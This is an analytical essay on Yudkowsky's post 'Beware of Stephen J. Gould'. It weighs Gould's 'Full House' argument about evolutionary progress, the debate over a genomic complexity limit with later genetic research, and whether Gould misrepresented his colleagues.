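# Yudkowsky's "Beware of Stephen J. Gould" and flattering pictures of evolution

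## What does the post accuse Gould of, and what did Gould's book say?

On 6 November 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, posted *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human thinking. The essay belongs to the Sequences, a long series of linked posts from 2006 to 2009 on reasoning, evolution and AI, now on the website LessWrong. Stephen Jay Gould was a palaeontologist, a professor of zoology at Harvard and, judging by the book list on Edge's *Stephen Jay Gould* (2001), a prolific popular author. He died of cancer in 2002, five years before the post, aged 60, according to the journal International Socialism (2003).

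Yudkowsky accuses Gould of telling the public that evolutionary biologists still believed in progress, some thirty years after they had abandoned the idea, so that he could pose as the man who corrected them. Yudkowsky's evidence is one book, *Full House* (1996), published in Britain as *Life's Grandeur*.

### Selection, mutation and progress

In *Full House* (1996), Gould reduces natural selection to three facts and an inference. Organisms produce more offspring than can survive. The offspring differ from one another, and they inherit some of those differences from their parents. So the survivors will tend to be the ones whose peculiarities happen to suit local conditions, and over many generations the population changes. His example is a mild Siberia that turns cold. The hairier elephants leave more calves, and eventually Siberia has woolly mammoths. A mammoth does better in the cold, but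 it isn't a better elephant in general. Adaptation can also make a body simpler. *Sacculina*, a parasite with barnacle ancestors, ends its life as a formless bag of reproductive tissue on the underside of a crab.

The differences ultimately come from mutations, which are errors in copying DNA. Biologists call the variant forms of a gene alleles. An occasional mutation helps its carriers and spreads. Many others do harm and disappear when their carriers die young or fail to breed. Because copying errors keep happening, selection has to maintain existing adaptations as well as create new ones, and Yudkowsky's case against Gould relies on this maintenance.

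In this dispute, "progress" means the idea that evolution tends towards something better or higher, usually with humans at the top. This differs from rising complexity, but Gould mostly argues about complexity because people can at least try to measure it.

### The argument of *Full House*

Gould's general point is that people see an average or a record rise and conclude that the whole group is moving, when only the spread within the group has changed. He imagines a country where everyone weighs 50 pounds, the minimum needed to survive. Fifteen percent of the people begin to eat heavily, and the rest eat as before. After two years the mean weight has risen to 65 pounds, but most people still weigh 50. For a skewed distribution like this, Gould prefers the mode, the most common value, to the mean.

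His long example is baseball. A batting average is hits divided by official turns at bat, so a .400 hitter gets a hit four times in ten. By 1996, no major-league player had hit .400 over a full season for more than half a century. Gould argues that this happened because everyone got better, though fans took it as a sign of decline. He went through the records and found that the mean for regular players had stayed near .260 throughout, partly because officials adjusted the rules whenever batters or pitchers gained an advantage. But the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, had shrunk, with fewer averages far from the mean on either side. If the standard deviation falls from .040 to .030, a .400 hitter goes from 3.5 standard deviations above the mean to about 4.7, or from very rare to practically nonexistent. Gould's reasoning is that the best players were already close to a "right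 wall", the limit of what a human body can do, and ordinary players closed the gap.

For the history of life, Gould reverses the picture. Life had to begin near a "left wall", the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so variation could spread only toward greater complexity. He illustrates this with the drunkard's walk, an example borrowed from teaching, in which a man staggers at random between the wall of a bar and the gutter. The man can't pass through the wall, so he always ends up in the gutter, even though each stagger is equally likely to go either way.

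In a small calculation that illustrates the mechanism, sixteen lineages start at complexity 1. At each step, half the lineages at every level go up by one and half go down by one, except that at level 1, the lowest possible, the half that would go down stay put.

| Steps taken | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
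| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 | 5 |

The mean and the maximum both rise. The mean rises only because downward steps have no effect on lineages at the wall. For lineages above 1, the steps up and down cancel out. The rise slows but does not stop. With a very large number of lineages, the mean would be about 8.5 after 100 steps and about 16.5 after 400, roughly doubling each time the number of steps quadruples.

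The toy model leaves out part of Gould's picture. After 100 steps, only about 8 per cent of its lineages are still at level 1, although no other level has more. Gould insists that bacteria have been the most common form of life by a wide margin for three and a half billion years, so his account requires simple forms to mostly stay simple while new species keep appearing.

*The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, a critical notice of the book, dismisses as absurd Gould's further suggestion that lineages may on the whole tend slightly towards simplicity. The arithmetic supports Gould here: if each lineage has a 60 per cent chance of stepping down and a 40 per cent chance of stepping up, the mean still rises from 1 and settles at 3, while a few lineages go well beyond that. The notice's better objection is that extra parts use energy, so natural selection acts on every increase and no lineage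 simply drifts into complexity. Gould does not deny that selection acts on these increases. He claims that local environments change in no consistent direction, so lineages adapting to them will gain complexity about as often as they lose it. Deciding whether that is true requires evidence that the drunkard's walk model does not provide.

Gould does offer some evidence, from planktonic forams, single-celled sea creatures with good fossil records. In three separate bursts of evolution the largest forams got larger, and textbooks take this as a sign that being larger is an advantage. Gould points out that each burst began with small species, and that the sieves used to collect the fossils let anything under 150 micrometres wash away, which creates a rather artificial left wall. Anthony Arnold and two colleagues then matched ancestors with descendants in a set of 342 species and found that descendants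 were smaller than their ancestors as often as they were larger. This is strong evidence about body size in forams, but it falls well short of establishing the same thing about complexity in life as a whole.

Gould thinks people cling to the idea of progress because geology frightened them. It showed that humans have existed only at the very end of the earth's history, which is easier to bear if the earlier billions of years were leading up to us. He replies that if life started again, it would nearly always produce some complex creatures, but almost never anything like a human being.

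Gould corrects, among others, a football player who joked about the evolutionary ladder, the self-help author M. Scott Peck, and a 1993 article in the journal *Science* that placed sponges far down the same ladder. He also corrects his Harvard colleague, the biologist E. O. Wilson, who wrote in 1992 that life had on average moved "from the simple and few to the more complex and numerous" and who defended the word "progress" outright.

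### Williams and the gene-centred turn

Yudkowsky's hero is George C. Williams, an American biologist who published *Adaptation and Natural Selection* in 1966. Many biologists of the time explained traits as being good for the species or the group. Williams replied that adaptation is an onerous concept, which biologists should use only where necessary and attribute to no higher level of organisation than the evidence demands. In nearly every case, that meant competition between alternative alleles within a population, regardless of the effect on the population as a whole. The book's summary on Inventaire, an online book catalogue, lists Alfred Emerson, A. H. Sturtevant and V. C. Wynne-Edwards among the theorists Williams criticised.

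In the same book, he challenged the idea of evolutionary progress. He argued that past a certain level of complexity, selection keeps organisms adapted by occasionally substituting one adaptive character for another, and that these substitutions do not amount to progress. He also proposed a limit on how much genetic information selection can preserve against copying errors, and suggested that most animals might have reached it long ago.

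Richard Dawkins brought much of this to a general audience in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Williams stayed obscure outside his field, but according to Edge's *George C. Williams*, nearly all evolutionary biologists admire him, including those who disagree with him. The abstract of *Fifty years of illumination about the natural levels of adaptation*, a 2016 article in *Current Biology*, still describes his theory of adaptation as robust. Yudkowsky therefore has good grounds for saying that Williams was a central figure whom a writer on evolution in 1996 had no excuse for not knowing.

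### The charge, step by step

Yudkowsky begins with a sarcastic summary of *Full House*, in which silly romantic biologists believe in progress until the statistically sophisticated Gould corrects them. He then disputes this account, saying that biologists did once believe in a climb from dinosaur to dog to man, but that Williams challenged the belief in 1966 and won the argument. He adds that nobody persecuted Williams and that the field moved on.

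The post goes on to say that Gould wrote as though none of this had happened, and attacked "romantic notions that no serious biologist had put forth since the 1960s". That claim is too strong, because Wilson was a serious biologist and had defended progress only four years before *Full House* appeared. Gould also acknowledges Williams. He lists the 1966 book in his bibliography and credits Williams with the term "effect" for an incidental consequence, as opposed to something selection has built for a purpose. He writes that "virtually every evolutionist who has ever considered the issue" in his terms has come to see apparent progress as incidental. The qualification "in his terms" narrows this claim considerably, and a reader could easily miss that Gould is conceding agreement among his colleagues.

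Some readers apparently did miss it. Publishers Weekly's review of *Full House* (1996) said that Gould had undercut a premise fundamental to the ideas of many evolutionists, and Kirkus Reviews predicted a wall of opposition from "pious and diehard progressivists". These trade reviews show that some professional reviewers came away with the impression Yudkowsky complains of, though two reviews are too few to represent public opinion.

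Yudkowsky then turns to Gould's own arguments, which he calls bizarre. He says they describe a random walk with a floor and no upper bound, when Williams had already argued that there is an upper bound. It is fair to criticize Gould for leaving out an upper bound, but he did not deny that one exists. In his epilogue, he remarks that he never addressed whether some constraint might eventually act as a "right wall", or upper limit, for life.

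The most original part of the post is Yudkowsky's explanation of why Gould would do this. He argues that a scientist who wants credit for bringing order to a field needs the field to be in disorder. If Gould had presented Williams's solutions as his own, someone would have compared the two texts, and newspaper editors understand plagiarism. Instead, Gould took the problem and left out Williams's solution. In Yudkowsky's phrase, he "stole Williams's chaos", which is too unusual an offense to explain to an editor.

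The theory assumes that Gould had only two choices, theft or pretence. He could also have cited Williams and agreed with him, as scientists often do and as he did over the word "effect". The theory also overstates Gould's self-promotion, judging by his preface. He calls his view of life's history unconventional, but of the book's largest claim, about variation as the basic reality, he writes, "I say nothing that has not been stated before by other folks".

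Yudkowsky then quotes two eminent critics, John Maynard Smith and John Tooby, to show that professionals held Gould in low regard. He does not claim to know that Gould lied, but he argues that self-serving error that persists after repeated correction shades into fraud, whatever the person privately believes. He ends by accusing Gould of "the moral equivalent of deliberate scientific fraud". In the comments, Michael Vassar suggested, more mildly, that Gould never understood the Williams revolution and took its members for a small sub-specialty he could safely ignore. Yudkowsky replied that this was far too charitable, because Gould had many critics and had mangled one subject after another. That reply relies on a pattern across Gould's career, but the post examines only one book in detail.

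Finally, the post advises anyone who has read Gould to try to "un-believe it all", especially the beliefs that Gould seemed to be attacking. That last part follows from the charge against Gould. Yudkowsky compares him to someone who attacks epicycles, the circles upon circles of ancient astronomy, as the current theory of the planets, and who proposes instead that planets move in straight lines. A reader might reject the straight lines and still come to think that astronomers believe in epicycles. Taken literally, though, the advice is too broad, since following it would also mean rejecting Gould's ordinary account of natural selection.

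### Which picture is the flattering one

The flattering picture of evolution is an ascent in which billions of years of life build up to human beings. Gould and Yudkowsky both reject it, sometimes in nearly the same words. Gould compares the survival of early animal lineages to a lottery. Yudkowsky says in the comments that humans gave up muscle, fangs and most of their sense of smell for better brains. He says this shift "just happened to win the lottery" and illustrates no general trend. He allows that evolution made real progress in some eras, after organisms acquired better ways of correcting copying errors, but not recently.

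Yudkowsky accuses Gould of misreporting what evolutionary biologists believed in 1996, not of offering a comforting theory of nature. If the report flatters anyone, it flatters Gould, by making him look clear-headed in a confused profession.

Whether Gould described his colleagues fairly depends on what they believed, not on whether he was right that complexity drifts. He slandered them if they had all agreed with him for thirty years, but not if enough of them still thought as Wilson did.

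## Is there a limit to complexity, and does evolution drift or climb?

The post's biological case against Gould rests on Williams's argument that there is a ceiling on the information a genome can hold. Williams reasoned that selection adds some information every generation, while mutation and other random processes remove some. The losses grow as the genome accumulates information, until they match the gains. *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* quotes his suggestion that all organisms above roughly the level of the simpler invertebrates "may have much the same amounts" of meaningful information, and may have had them since the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago.

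It is hard to dispute that complexity has some maximum. The claim that most animals reached it long ago is much stronger, and it holds only if the maximum is fairly low. Yudkowsky needs this stronger claim to argue that evolution stopped accumulating complexity.

"Information" here means how far selection, rather than chance, has determined a genome. The unit is the bit, a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

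### The 25-megabyte limit

On 4 November 2007, two days before the Gould post, Yudkowsky tried to estimate the upper limit on complexity in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, on average two of the 16 survive to breed. He counts this as 3 bits of selection, because halving the group three times leaves one in eight. For mammals he estimates about 1 bit a generation, which is equivalent to two parents having four children and only the fitter two surviving to breed. Many mammals have more than four offspring, but selection doesn't reliably pick out the fittest.

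He then applies a rule that biologists sometimes call "one mutation, one death". A mutation that always kills the embryo causes one death and disappears at once. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 may spread to 10,000 carriers before it kills one of them. Either way, each new harmful mutation eventually causes about one death, so a base (a single letter of DNA) that matters slightly takes as much selection to maintain as one that matters a great deal.

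Mammals miscopy about one base in 100 million per generation. A genome with 100 million meaningful bases would therefore pick up about one harmful error with every copy, and if removing each error takes one death, 1 bit of selection can't remove many more. DNA has four letters, so each base holds at most 2 bits, and 100 million bases hold at most 25 megabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so by this estimate about 97 per cent of it must be junk.

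### Why the calculation failed

Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check his reasoning, and its results contradicted it. In the simulation, pairs mate at random and have four children each, and the better half of the population survives. Wei Dai, a reader of the blog, rewrote the program in another language and found that the amount of information a population can maintain scales with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would therefore quadruple that amount, whereas Yudkowsky's argument implies it would only double.

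The flaw, according to a summary of the discussion on LessWrong, is that one death can remove many mutations. Suppose the average genome carries 100 harmful mutations, scattered at random. The standard deviation is then the square root of 100, or 10, so most individuals carry between 90 and 110. If the half of the population with the most mutations dies, the survivors carry an average of about 92, which is about 0.8 standard deviations below the old average. The population can therefore take on about eight new harmful mutations per genome every generation without getting worse, whereas Yudkowsky's rule allowed about one.

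The same arithmetic applies to a whole human genome. If all 3 billion bases mattered, each copy would bring about 30 new harmful errors. Selection can remove 30 per generation once the standard deviation reaches about 37, which happens when the average genome carries some 1,400 harmful mutations, or one wrong base in every two million. In this model, the entire genome could be meaningful, as Yudkowsky noticed with some alarm.

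The model's assumptions favor selection, however. It assumes that mating is random and that the worse half of the population dies every time, with no role for luck. It also depends on sexual reproduction, which reshuffles mutations so that every generation again contains some individuals with unusually many and some with unusually few.

Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* uses a thought experiment to define precisely how much information selection can put into a genome. A geneticist in prison can send messages only by breeding fruit flies in her cell, and a colleague outside catches one of the released flies and reads its genome. The limit is the longest message she could send this way. It scales as the inverse square of the mutation rate with sex, and roughly as the inverse of the mutation rate without sex, as Yudkowsky's limit does. The inverse-square result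 also requires a large population, about 25 million breeding individuals at the mammalian error rate, and many mammals have never been close to that numerous. So the simulation shows that Yudkowsky's derivation fails, but it doesn't establish the actual limit.

Yudkowsky added a warning to the post that "only the math I tried to calculate myself" had failed. He suggested that, until he understood why, readers cite only Williams's arguments and the Human Genome Project's finding that humans have fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes.

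This was candid, but I think the damage goes a little further than the addendum admits.

The Gould post leaves out the 25 megabytes but keeps the premise that any given amount of DNA takes the same amount of selection to maintain, and derives the upper bound from that premise. The premise is false in the simulation. The gene count is also weak support, because it doesn't measure how much information the genes and their regulatory DNA contain.

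### How high the ceiling might be

The idea that a family of 16 yields 3 bits came from Robert Worden, who published a speed limit for evolution in 1995. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to that paper, Worden (2022) repeats the claim that if a pair has N offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. He counts only information that shows in bodies or behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed.

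In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer. In his model, a population that reproduces sexually can gain information at a rate of about the square root of the genome's size in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is up to 10,000 bits per generation.

Worden objects that MacKay adds up good and bad bits to get an individual's fitness, whereas real genes depend on one another. In a chain of chemical reactions, one broken enzyme stops the whole chain, however good the others are. The criticism is fair, though Worden concedes that his own proof isn't rigorous and that both results depend on the choice of model. MacKay objected that Worden gave each genotype a fixed chance of having children instead of making individuals compete. Yudkowsky's program makes them compete, which may be why a limit borrowed from Worden didn't show up in it.

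Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, treat the question more generally by comparing the outcomes that evolution would produce with and without selection. The more the two sets of outcomes differ, the more information selection has put into the population. They prove that the gain per generation can't exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies (and by two, where selection acts on both parents). The old limit of about one bit corresponds to an extreme case where selection is so strong that a new gene takes over the population in a single generation. With 10,000 breeding individuals and modest variation in fitness, their bound would allow about 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, although they doubt that this ever happened.

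The speed limit applies to how fast selection can accumulate information, not to how much it can maintain. Hledík and his colleagues prove no general limit on the amount maintained, but they estimate it for particular cases. When selection is strong enough to remove every harmful mutation as soon as it appears, a population can maintain about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the error rate per site. Killing the worse half of each generation amounts to exactly one unit. At Yudkowsky's error rate, this comes to about 70 million bits, stored at 70 million sites with two possible letters each. His figure of 100 million bases was therefore a decent estimate for this one case, although his derivation was faulty.

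Weak selection acting on many sites at once raises the estimate to about N/μ bits per unit of cost, where N is the population size. For 10,000 individuals that is a trillion bits, more than a hundred times what the human genome could physically store. This is possible because no single site has to have the better variant. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 individuals had 1,000 sites each, and selection only slightly favoured the better variant at every site. Each site held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits, at a cost of about a thousandth of a unit per generation. Real genomes will do worse, because neighbouring genes are inherited together, genes interact, and some sites are under strong selection. The researchers say more work is needed before anyone can put a figure on a real organism.

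### How much of the human genome matters

Geneticists can also approach the question by looking for bases that have changed less over evolutionary time than chance would predict, presumably because selection has been removing mutations there. In 2023 Matthew Christmas and colleagues did this with the genomes of 240 placental mammals. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) gives their estimate as at least 332 million bases, or 11.6 per cent of the 2.85 billion they examined. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 10.7 per cent of the genome. The estimate is roughly three times Yudkowsky's upper limit.

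*Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, a companion study, identifies about 101 million individual bases as constrained. The match with Yudkowsky's 100 million is a coincidence, since the figure depends on how strict a statistical threshold the researchers chose. They estimate that about 13 per cent of the genome is under some degree of constraint.

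Three times as many bases do not necessarily carry three times as much information, because selection on many of them is weak. Di and her colleagues used variation among living people to estimate how harmful new mutations are outside the protein-coding regions. They concluded that mutations in about 7 to 9 per cent of this DNA are harmful. Even at the candidate functional sites most conserved among primates, most harmful mutations reduce a carrier's fitness by less than one part in a thousand.

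Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show that counting the sites under selection can greatly overstate the information selection has created. A simple count for humans, with 7 per cent of the genome under selection, gives 49 megabytes. But they describe a model in which every site alters the effect of every other. In that model, a genome of 5 million sites that starts from a random sequence stops evolving after about 17 helpful mutations, because any further single change would do harm. A simple count would attribute all 5 million sites to selection, even though chance set nearly all of them. The human genome might therefore contain less than 25 megabytes of information after all.

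Yudkowsky hoped that deaths alone could show that most of the genome is junk. Dan Graur argued along these lines in 2017 by comparing the average person with an ideal person who has no harmful mutations. If much of the genome mattered, he argued, the ideal person would need an absurd number of children. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens reply in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) that this ideal person will never exist. Even if only 5 per cent of the genome is functional, the chance that a given individual has no harmful mutations is about one in 10¹³⁹. They base their calculation on the fittest person likely to occur among a billion. If each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 0.1 per cent, that person would need only 1.88 times the average fitness, even if the whole genome were functional. If each reduces it by 1 per cent, the figure is 7.39, which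 is harder to believe.

They conclude that the burden of harmful mutations probably doesn't limit the functional fraction of the genome very much. They take no position on what that fraction is and allow that it may be quite low. Yudkowsky may well be right that most human DNA is junk, but the evidence for this comes from comparing genomes rather than from calculating how many deaths it takes to remove harmful mutations.

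### Does a ceiling rule out drift?

A ceiling on complexity, if there is one, would limit Gould's random walk but would not by itself refute it. In the sixteen-lineage version of the drunkard's walk, a ceiling at level 5 would change nothing in the first four steps. After that, lineages that would have gone past 5 stay there, and in the long run the lineages spread evenly over the five levels, with a mean of 3. The mean stops rising, but every step is still random.

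Yudkowsky makes a better argument in brackets. A genome far below its ceiling has few adaptations to lose, so it should gain new ones faster than it loses old ones, and complexity should tend to increase until it gets near the limit. Palaeontologists would call this a driven trend, in which lineages change in one direction more often than the other. Gould's is a passive trend, with no preferred direction. If Yudkowsky is right, Gould's random walk doesn't describe the early history of life. Awkwardly for Yudkowsky, his account has more of a climb in it than Gould's.

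Bacteria are a problem for the argument. Yudkowsky suggests in the comments that they copy DNA less accurately and so have a lower limit on complexity. But Galeota-Sprung and colleagues cite estimates that the gut bacterium *E. coli* acquires only about one harmful mutation per 10,000 genome copies. Yudkowsky's rule would then allow its genome to hold thousands of times more information than it does, and bacteria have had billions of years to add it. Something other than copying errors keeps them simple. Perhaps extra genes do a bacterium more harm than good, which would fit Gould's view that adaptation has no general preference for complexity.

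Williams's suggestion that most animals have similar amounts of information has barely been tested. Christmas and colleagues also estimated that four other mammals have between 239 and 367 million bases of constrained DNA. According to Ponting, they concluded that their method can't determine whether the true amount varies among mammals.

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for the same blog, objected in the comments that there are many concepts of complexity, and that not all of them translate into bits of genetic information. He said that some of the other kinds might still be increasing, in either mean or spread. Yudkowsky replied that Williams had argued against recent progress in several kinds of complexity, including complexity of bodily form, and that Gould had therefore still misrepresented the field.

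That tells us what biologists thought, but Hanson asked what happened. The argument from copying errors concerns a limit on genetic information, and a body can gain new kinds of parts by using the same genes in new combinations. Yudkowsky also says in the comments that better vertebrate brains "must necessarily" have meant a loss of complexity elsewhere, which follows only if vertebrates were already at the limit. Another commenter thought the loss of smell was the only human loss on Yudkowsky's list that might come close to offsetting the gain in brains, and doubted that either of them could compare such changes well enough to tell.

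Fossils preserve bodies, so researchers can use them to test for trends that genomes can't show, though size is much easier to measure than complexity. Cope's rule is the idea that animal lineages tend to get larger over time. According to Stanford News (2015), corals and dinosaurs seem to follow it, while birds and insects do not, and some scientists suspected that the apparent increases were only drift. A team at Stanford therefore collected body sizes for 17,208 genera of marine animals from the past 542 million years and reported the results in *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015).

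The average body volume had increased 150-fold. The largest had increased more than 100,000-fold, while the smallest had shrunk by less than a factor of ten. The team found that neutral drift from a small starting size can't explain these changes, although they look at first like Gould's picture, in which the smallest animals stay about the same size while the largest get larger. They also didn't find that selection had persistently favoured larger individuals within populations. Most of the increase occurred because some classes of animals produced more new genera than others, which shifted the balance towards larger-bodied classes.

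This counts against Gould's use of body size as an example of drift, but it doesn't contradict his plankton data. Descendants could be smaller than their ancestors as often as they were larger, and average size would still rise if groups of large animals branched more. Complexity may not behave the same way, since a whale is vastly bigger than a mouse but has much the same organs.

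## Did Gould misrepresent biologists, and was his reputation "mud"?

Yudkowsky makes claims about what biologists believed in 1996, what they thought of Gould, and whether Gould was dishonest. These claims need separate evidence, because Gould could have had a poor reputation among his peers and still have described their views on progress correctly.

### Who still believed in progress?

Wilson was still defending the idea of progress in evolution in 1992. Yudkowsky can't easily dismiss him, because *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* quotes the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby's list of major biologists who had tried to correct Gould, and the list includes Wilson.

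Wilson was not the only biologist to write favourably about progress. Gagler (2026), a doctoral student in evolutionary biology who commented on the post, had been reading a 1994 collection of essays on the field's big debates. Its first chapter is about progress and includes favourable essays by Wilson and the geneticist Francisco Ayala. Ayala held that "progress" means nothing until someone names a standard, and that by some standards, such as an animal's ability to gather information about its surroundings, certain lineages had advanced.

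The philosopher Michael Ruse, in Metanexus' *Being Mean to Stephen Jay Gould*, calls Richard Dawkins the most ardent living proponent of the idea that selection gives evolution a direction. In Dawkins's account, this happens through arms races in which faster predators favour faster prey and vice versa, until the competition moves to brains, which he compares to on-board computers. Ruse doubts this, partly because the fossils show no clear pattern of predators and prey getting faster.

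In *Human chauvinism* (1997), his review of *Full House* for the journal *Evolution*, Dawkins agreed with Gould that it is vain to measure other species by their likeness to humans. But he defined progress instead as a lineage's accumulation of features that fit it to its own way of life, and he argued that adaptive evolution is progressive in that sense. So Dawkins, whom Yudkowsky names as a founder of the "Williams Revolution", defended a form of progress while reviewing the book that supposedly attacked a dead idea. The abstract of *Evolutionary Progress from Darwin to Dawkins* (1999) described biologists as "deeply divided" on the question.

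Yudkowsky's claim about complexity is better supported. He thought it extremely unlikely that any modern theorist believed evolution was accumulating complexity. John Maynard Smith, the British biologist who brought game theory into the study of evolution, wrote with Eörs Szathmáry in 1995 that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex, and no evidence that they generally do. But they thought complexity had risen in a few large jumps, such as the origin of cells with nuclei. John Tyler Bonner, however, argued in a 1988 book that natural selection had favoured greater size and complexity. He also complained that his colleagues thought it bad form to call the sequence from bacteria to humans a progression, which suggests he felt he was in a minority.

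Gould's own position had also changed. The journalist Robert Wright, a declared opponent, had given Gould's 1989 book *Wonderful Life* a harsh review. He recalled in Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002) that Gould wouldn't even concede in that book that complexity had tended to grow, but later conceded it in *Full House*.

How far Gould misled anyone also depends on whom he was correcting. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books, who admired *Full House*, wrote in October 1996 that Gould was "a little too vigorous" in demolishing a supposedly universal view. The reviewer thought this view was partly a straw man as far as active researchers were concerned, but that the public still held it. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who had read the book the year before, also took it to be about laymen's impressions, including his own, which he said it had corrected. The trade reviewers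 of 1996 had read it differently. Gould probably exaggerated how common belief in progress was among his colleagues, but Yudkowsky's claim that nobody serious held it is further from the truth.

Gould's chapter *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995), published a year before *Full House*, is a better example of what Yudkowsky complains of. In it, Gould rejected the philosopher Helena Cronin's claim that the gene-centred view had transformed biology as wrong "in a purely factual or Gallup Poll sense". He said that very few people in the profession took the view seriously, but he cited no poll. He did allow that selection sometimes acts on genes, and he may have been right that most biologists thought it acts mainly on organisms. A follower of Williams can agree with those biologists, since genes usually spread through the bodies they help to build. Still, a lay reader would have learned very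 little from Gould's discussion about how much Williams had changed the field.

### The witnesses against him

The harshest line in the post comes from Maynard Smith, who wrote that the evolutionary biologists with whom he had discussed Gould's work tended to think his ideas "so confused as to be hardly worth bothering with". He didn't say how many such conversations he had had or with whom. The remark appeared on 30 November 1995, before *Full House*, so it can't be about that book. Maynard Smith was reviewing *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and the longest chapter of Dennett's book attacked Gould.

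The quarrel went back to at least 1992, when Gould reviewed Cronin's book *The Ant and the Peacock*, for which Maynard Smith had written the preface. In a letter of January 1993, Maynard Smith called the review "curiously ill-tempered". Gould had written that biologists had not resolved the puzzle of altruism in ants. He turned out to accept the standard solution, that ants help close relatives who carry the same genes, and objected only that this doesn't explain human altruism.

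Dennett also wrote in, with the more general accusation that Gould would attribute an extreme view to his opponents, refute it, and then present the evidence that they had never held it as their concession to him. For instance, Dennett quoted Cronin denying that every trait is an adaptation, the view he said Gould had attributed to her. Gould replied that his review had barely discussed adaptation. He also quoted Cronin calling genes "the only serious candidates for units of selection", so he hadn't invented that part of her position. His answer on mass extinctions was weaker. Dennett said no adaptationist need deny their importance, and Gould responded by quoting Darwin, which doesn't show that Cronin or Dawkins agreed with Darwin.

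Tooby wrote in a 1997 letter that Gould's credibility among professionals was "non-existent". According to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *The Critical Eye*, Gould had just published two articles in the New York Review of Books, and one of his two main examples of bad evolutionary psychology was a book Tooby had edited with Leda Cosmides. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in the same magazine that Gould had called the field's ideas and proponents "foolish", "fatuous" and "pathetic". Tooby was in a good position to know what his colleagues thought, but he was also answering an insult, and the dispute was about explaining human minds, not about progress.

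The biologist John Alcock gave more detail in a Boston Review article about 25 years of Gould's magazine essays. Gould had said that asking what a trait is for often distracts from asking how it develops. Alcock answered that biologists had treated these as complementary questions since the 1960s. Gould had also dismissed the idea that a male might gain by letting his mate eat him. Maydianne Andrade tested this idea on redback spiders, whose males somersault into the female's jaws while mating, and found that eaten males fertilised more of the eggs.

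The spider result shows that Gould could be wrong about animals. For Yudkowsky's purposes, Alcock's more important complaint is that Gould told the public adaptationists were content with untested stories, when many were running experiments like Andrade's. Alcock was defending his own field. He worked in the tradition of sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution, which Gould had campaigned against for decades.

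Jerry Coyne and Brian Charlesworth also criticized Gould's best-known theory, punctuated equilibrium, which he and Niles Eldredge proposed in 1972. It holds that most species change little for millions of years, and that new ones branch off quickly by geological standards. In the New York Review of Books in August 1997, Dennett quoted Coyne and Charlesworth's complaint in *Science* that Gould and Eldredge had put forward so many versions of the theory that nobody could describe it accurately. Dennett himself charged that Gould had for a time presented it as a theory of sudden leaps, and later denied having done so. According to Sterelny, in *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, Gould and Dawkins agreed that adaptations normally arise through many small changes, so if Gould ever held the more radical version, he gave it up.

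### The witnesses for him

Gould replied to Maynard Smith in *Darwinian Fundamentalism* (1997). He suspected that the unnamed biologists were "a very small circle of true believers", and he quoted Maynard Smith's earlier writing in his own defence. In 1981 Maynard Smith had called his wish to argue with Gould a compliment. In 1984, after hearing Gould lecture at Cambridge, he wrote in *Nature* that population geneticists used to tell palaeontologists to go and find another fossil. He credited a group led in part by Gould with changing this, and welcomed palaeontology back to "the high table" of evolutionary theory. Maynard Smith may have changed his mind over the next eleven years, but he had argued with Gould at length and had evidently thought his ideas worth discussing.

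The biochemist Larry Moran, in Sandwalk's *Maynard Smith on Stephen Jay Gould* (2008), pointed out that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had elected Gould its president. Gould was also a member of the US National Academy of Sciences. In 2008 the Linnean Society of London awarded its Darwin–Wallace Medal posthumously to both Gould and Maynard Smith. The presidency is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he says in the post that many scientists outside evolutionary biology admired Gould. The medal is stronger evidence because it honours work on evolution.

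Counting citations hasn't settled the matter. According to Metanexus, Ruse reported that his citation analysis suggested Maynard Smith might be right about the profession's attitude to Gould's theories. Moran replied, in effect, that textbooks cite Gould on a long list of topics and hardly mention Maynard Smith. Researchers also cite work out of courtesy or to rebut it. Gould suspected that people often cited his "spandrels" paper only to show that they knew an opposing literature existed.

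That paper, which he wrote with the geneticist Richard Lewontin in 1979, takes its name from the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Artists fill them with mosaics, but the spaces are there because of the arches. In the same way, a useful trait may have started as a by-product of something else. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Williams had used a flying fish to make a similar point in 1966. Falling back into the water is good for the fish, but gravity explains it without selection. The commenter thought Gould and Lewontin should have cited Williams. Williams's own criticism of Gould was much milder than "mud". He wrote in 1995 that he had trouble understanding Gould's persistent efforts to play down natural selection.

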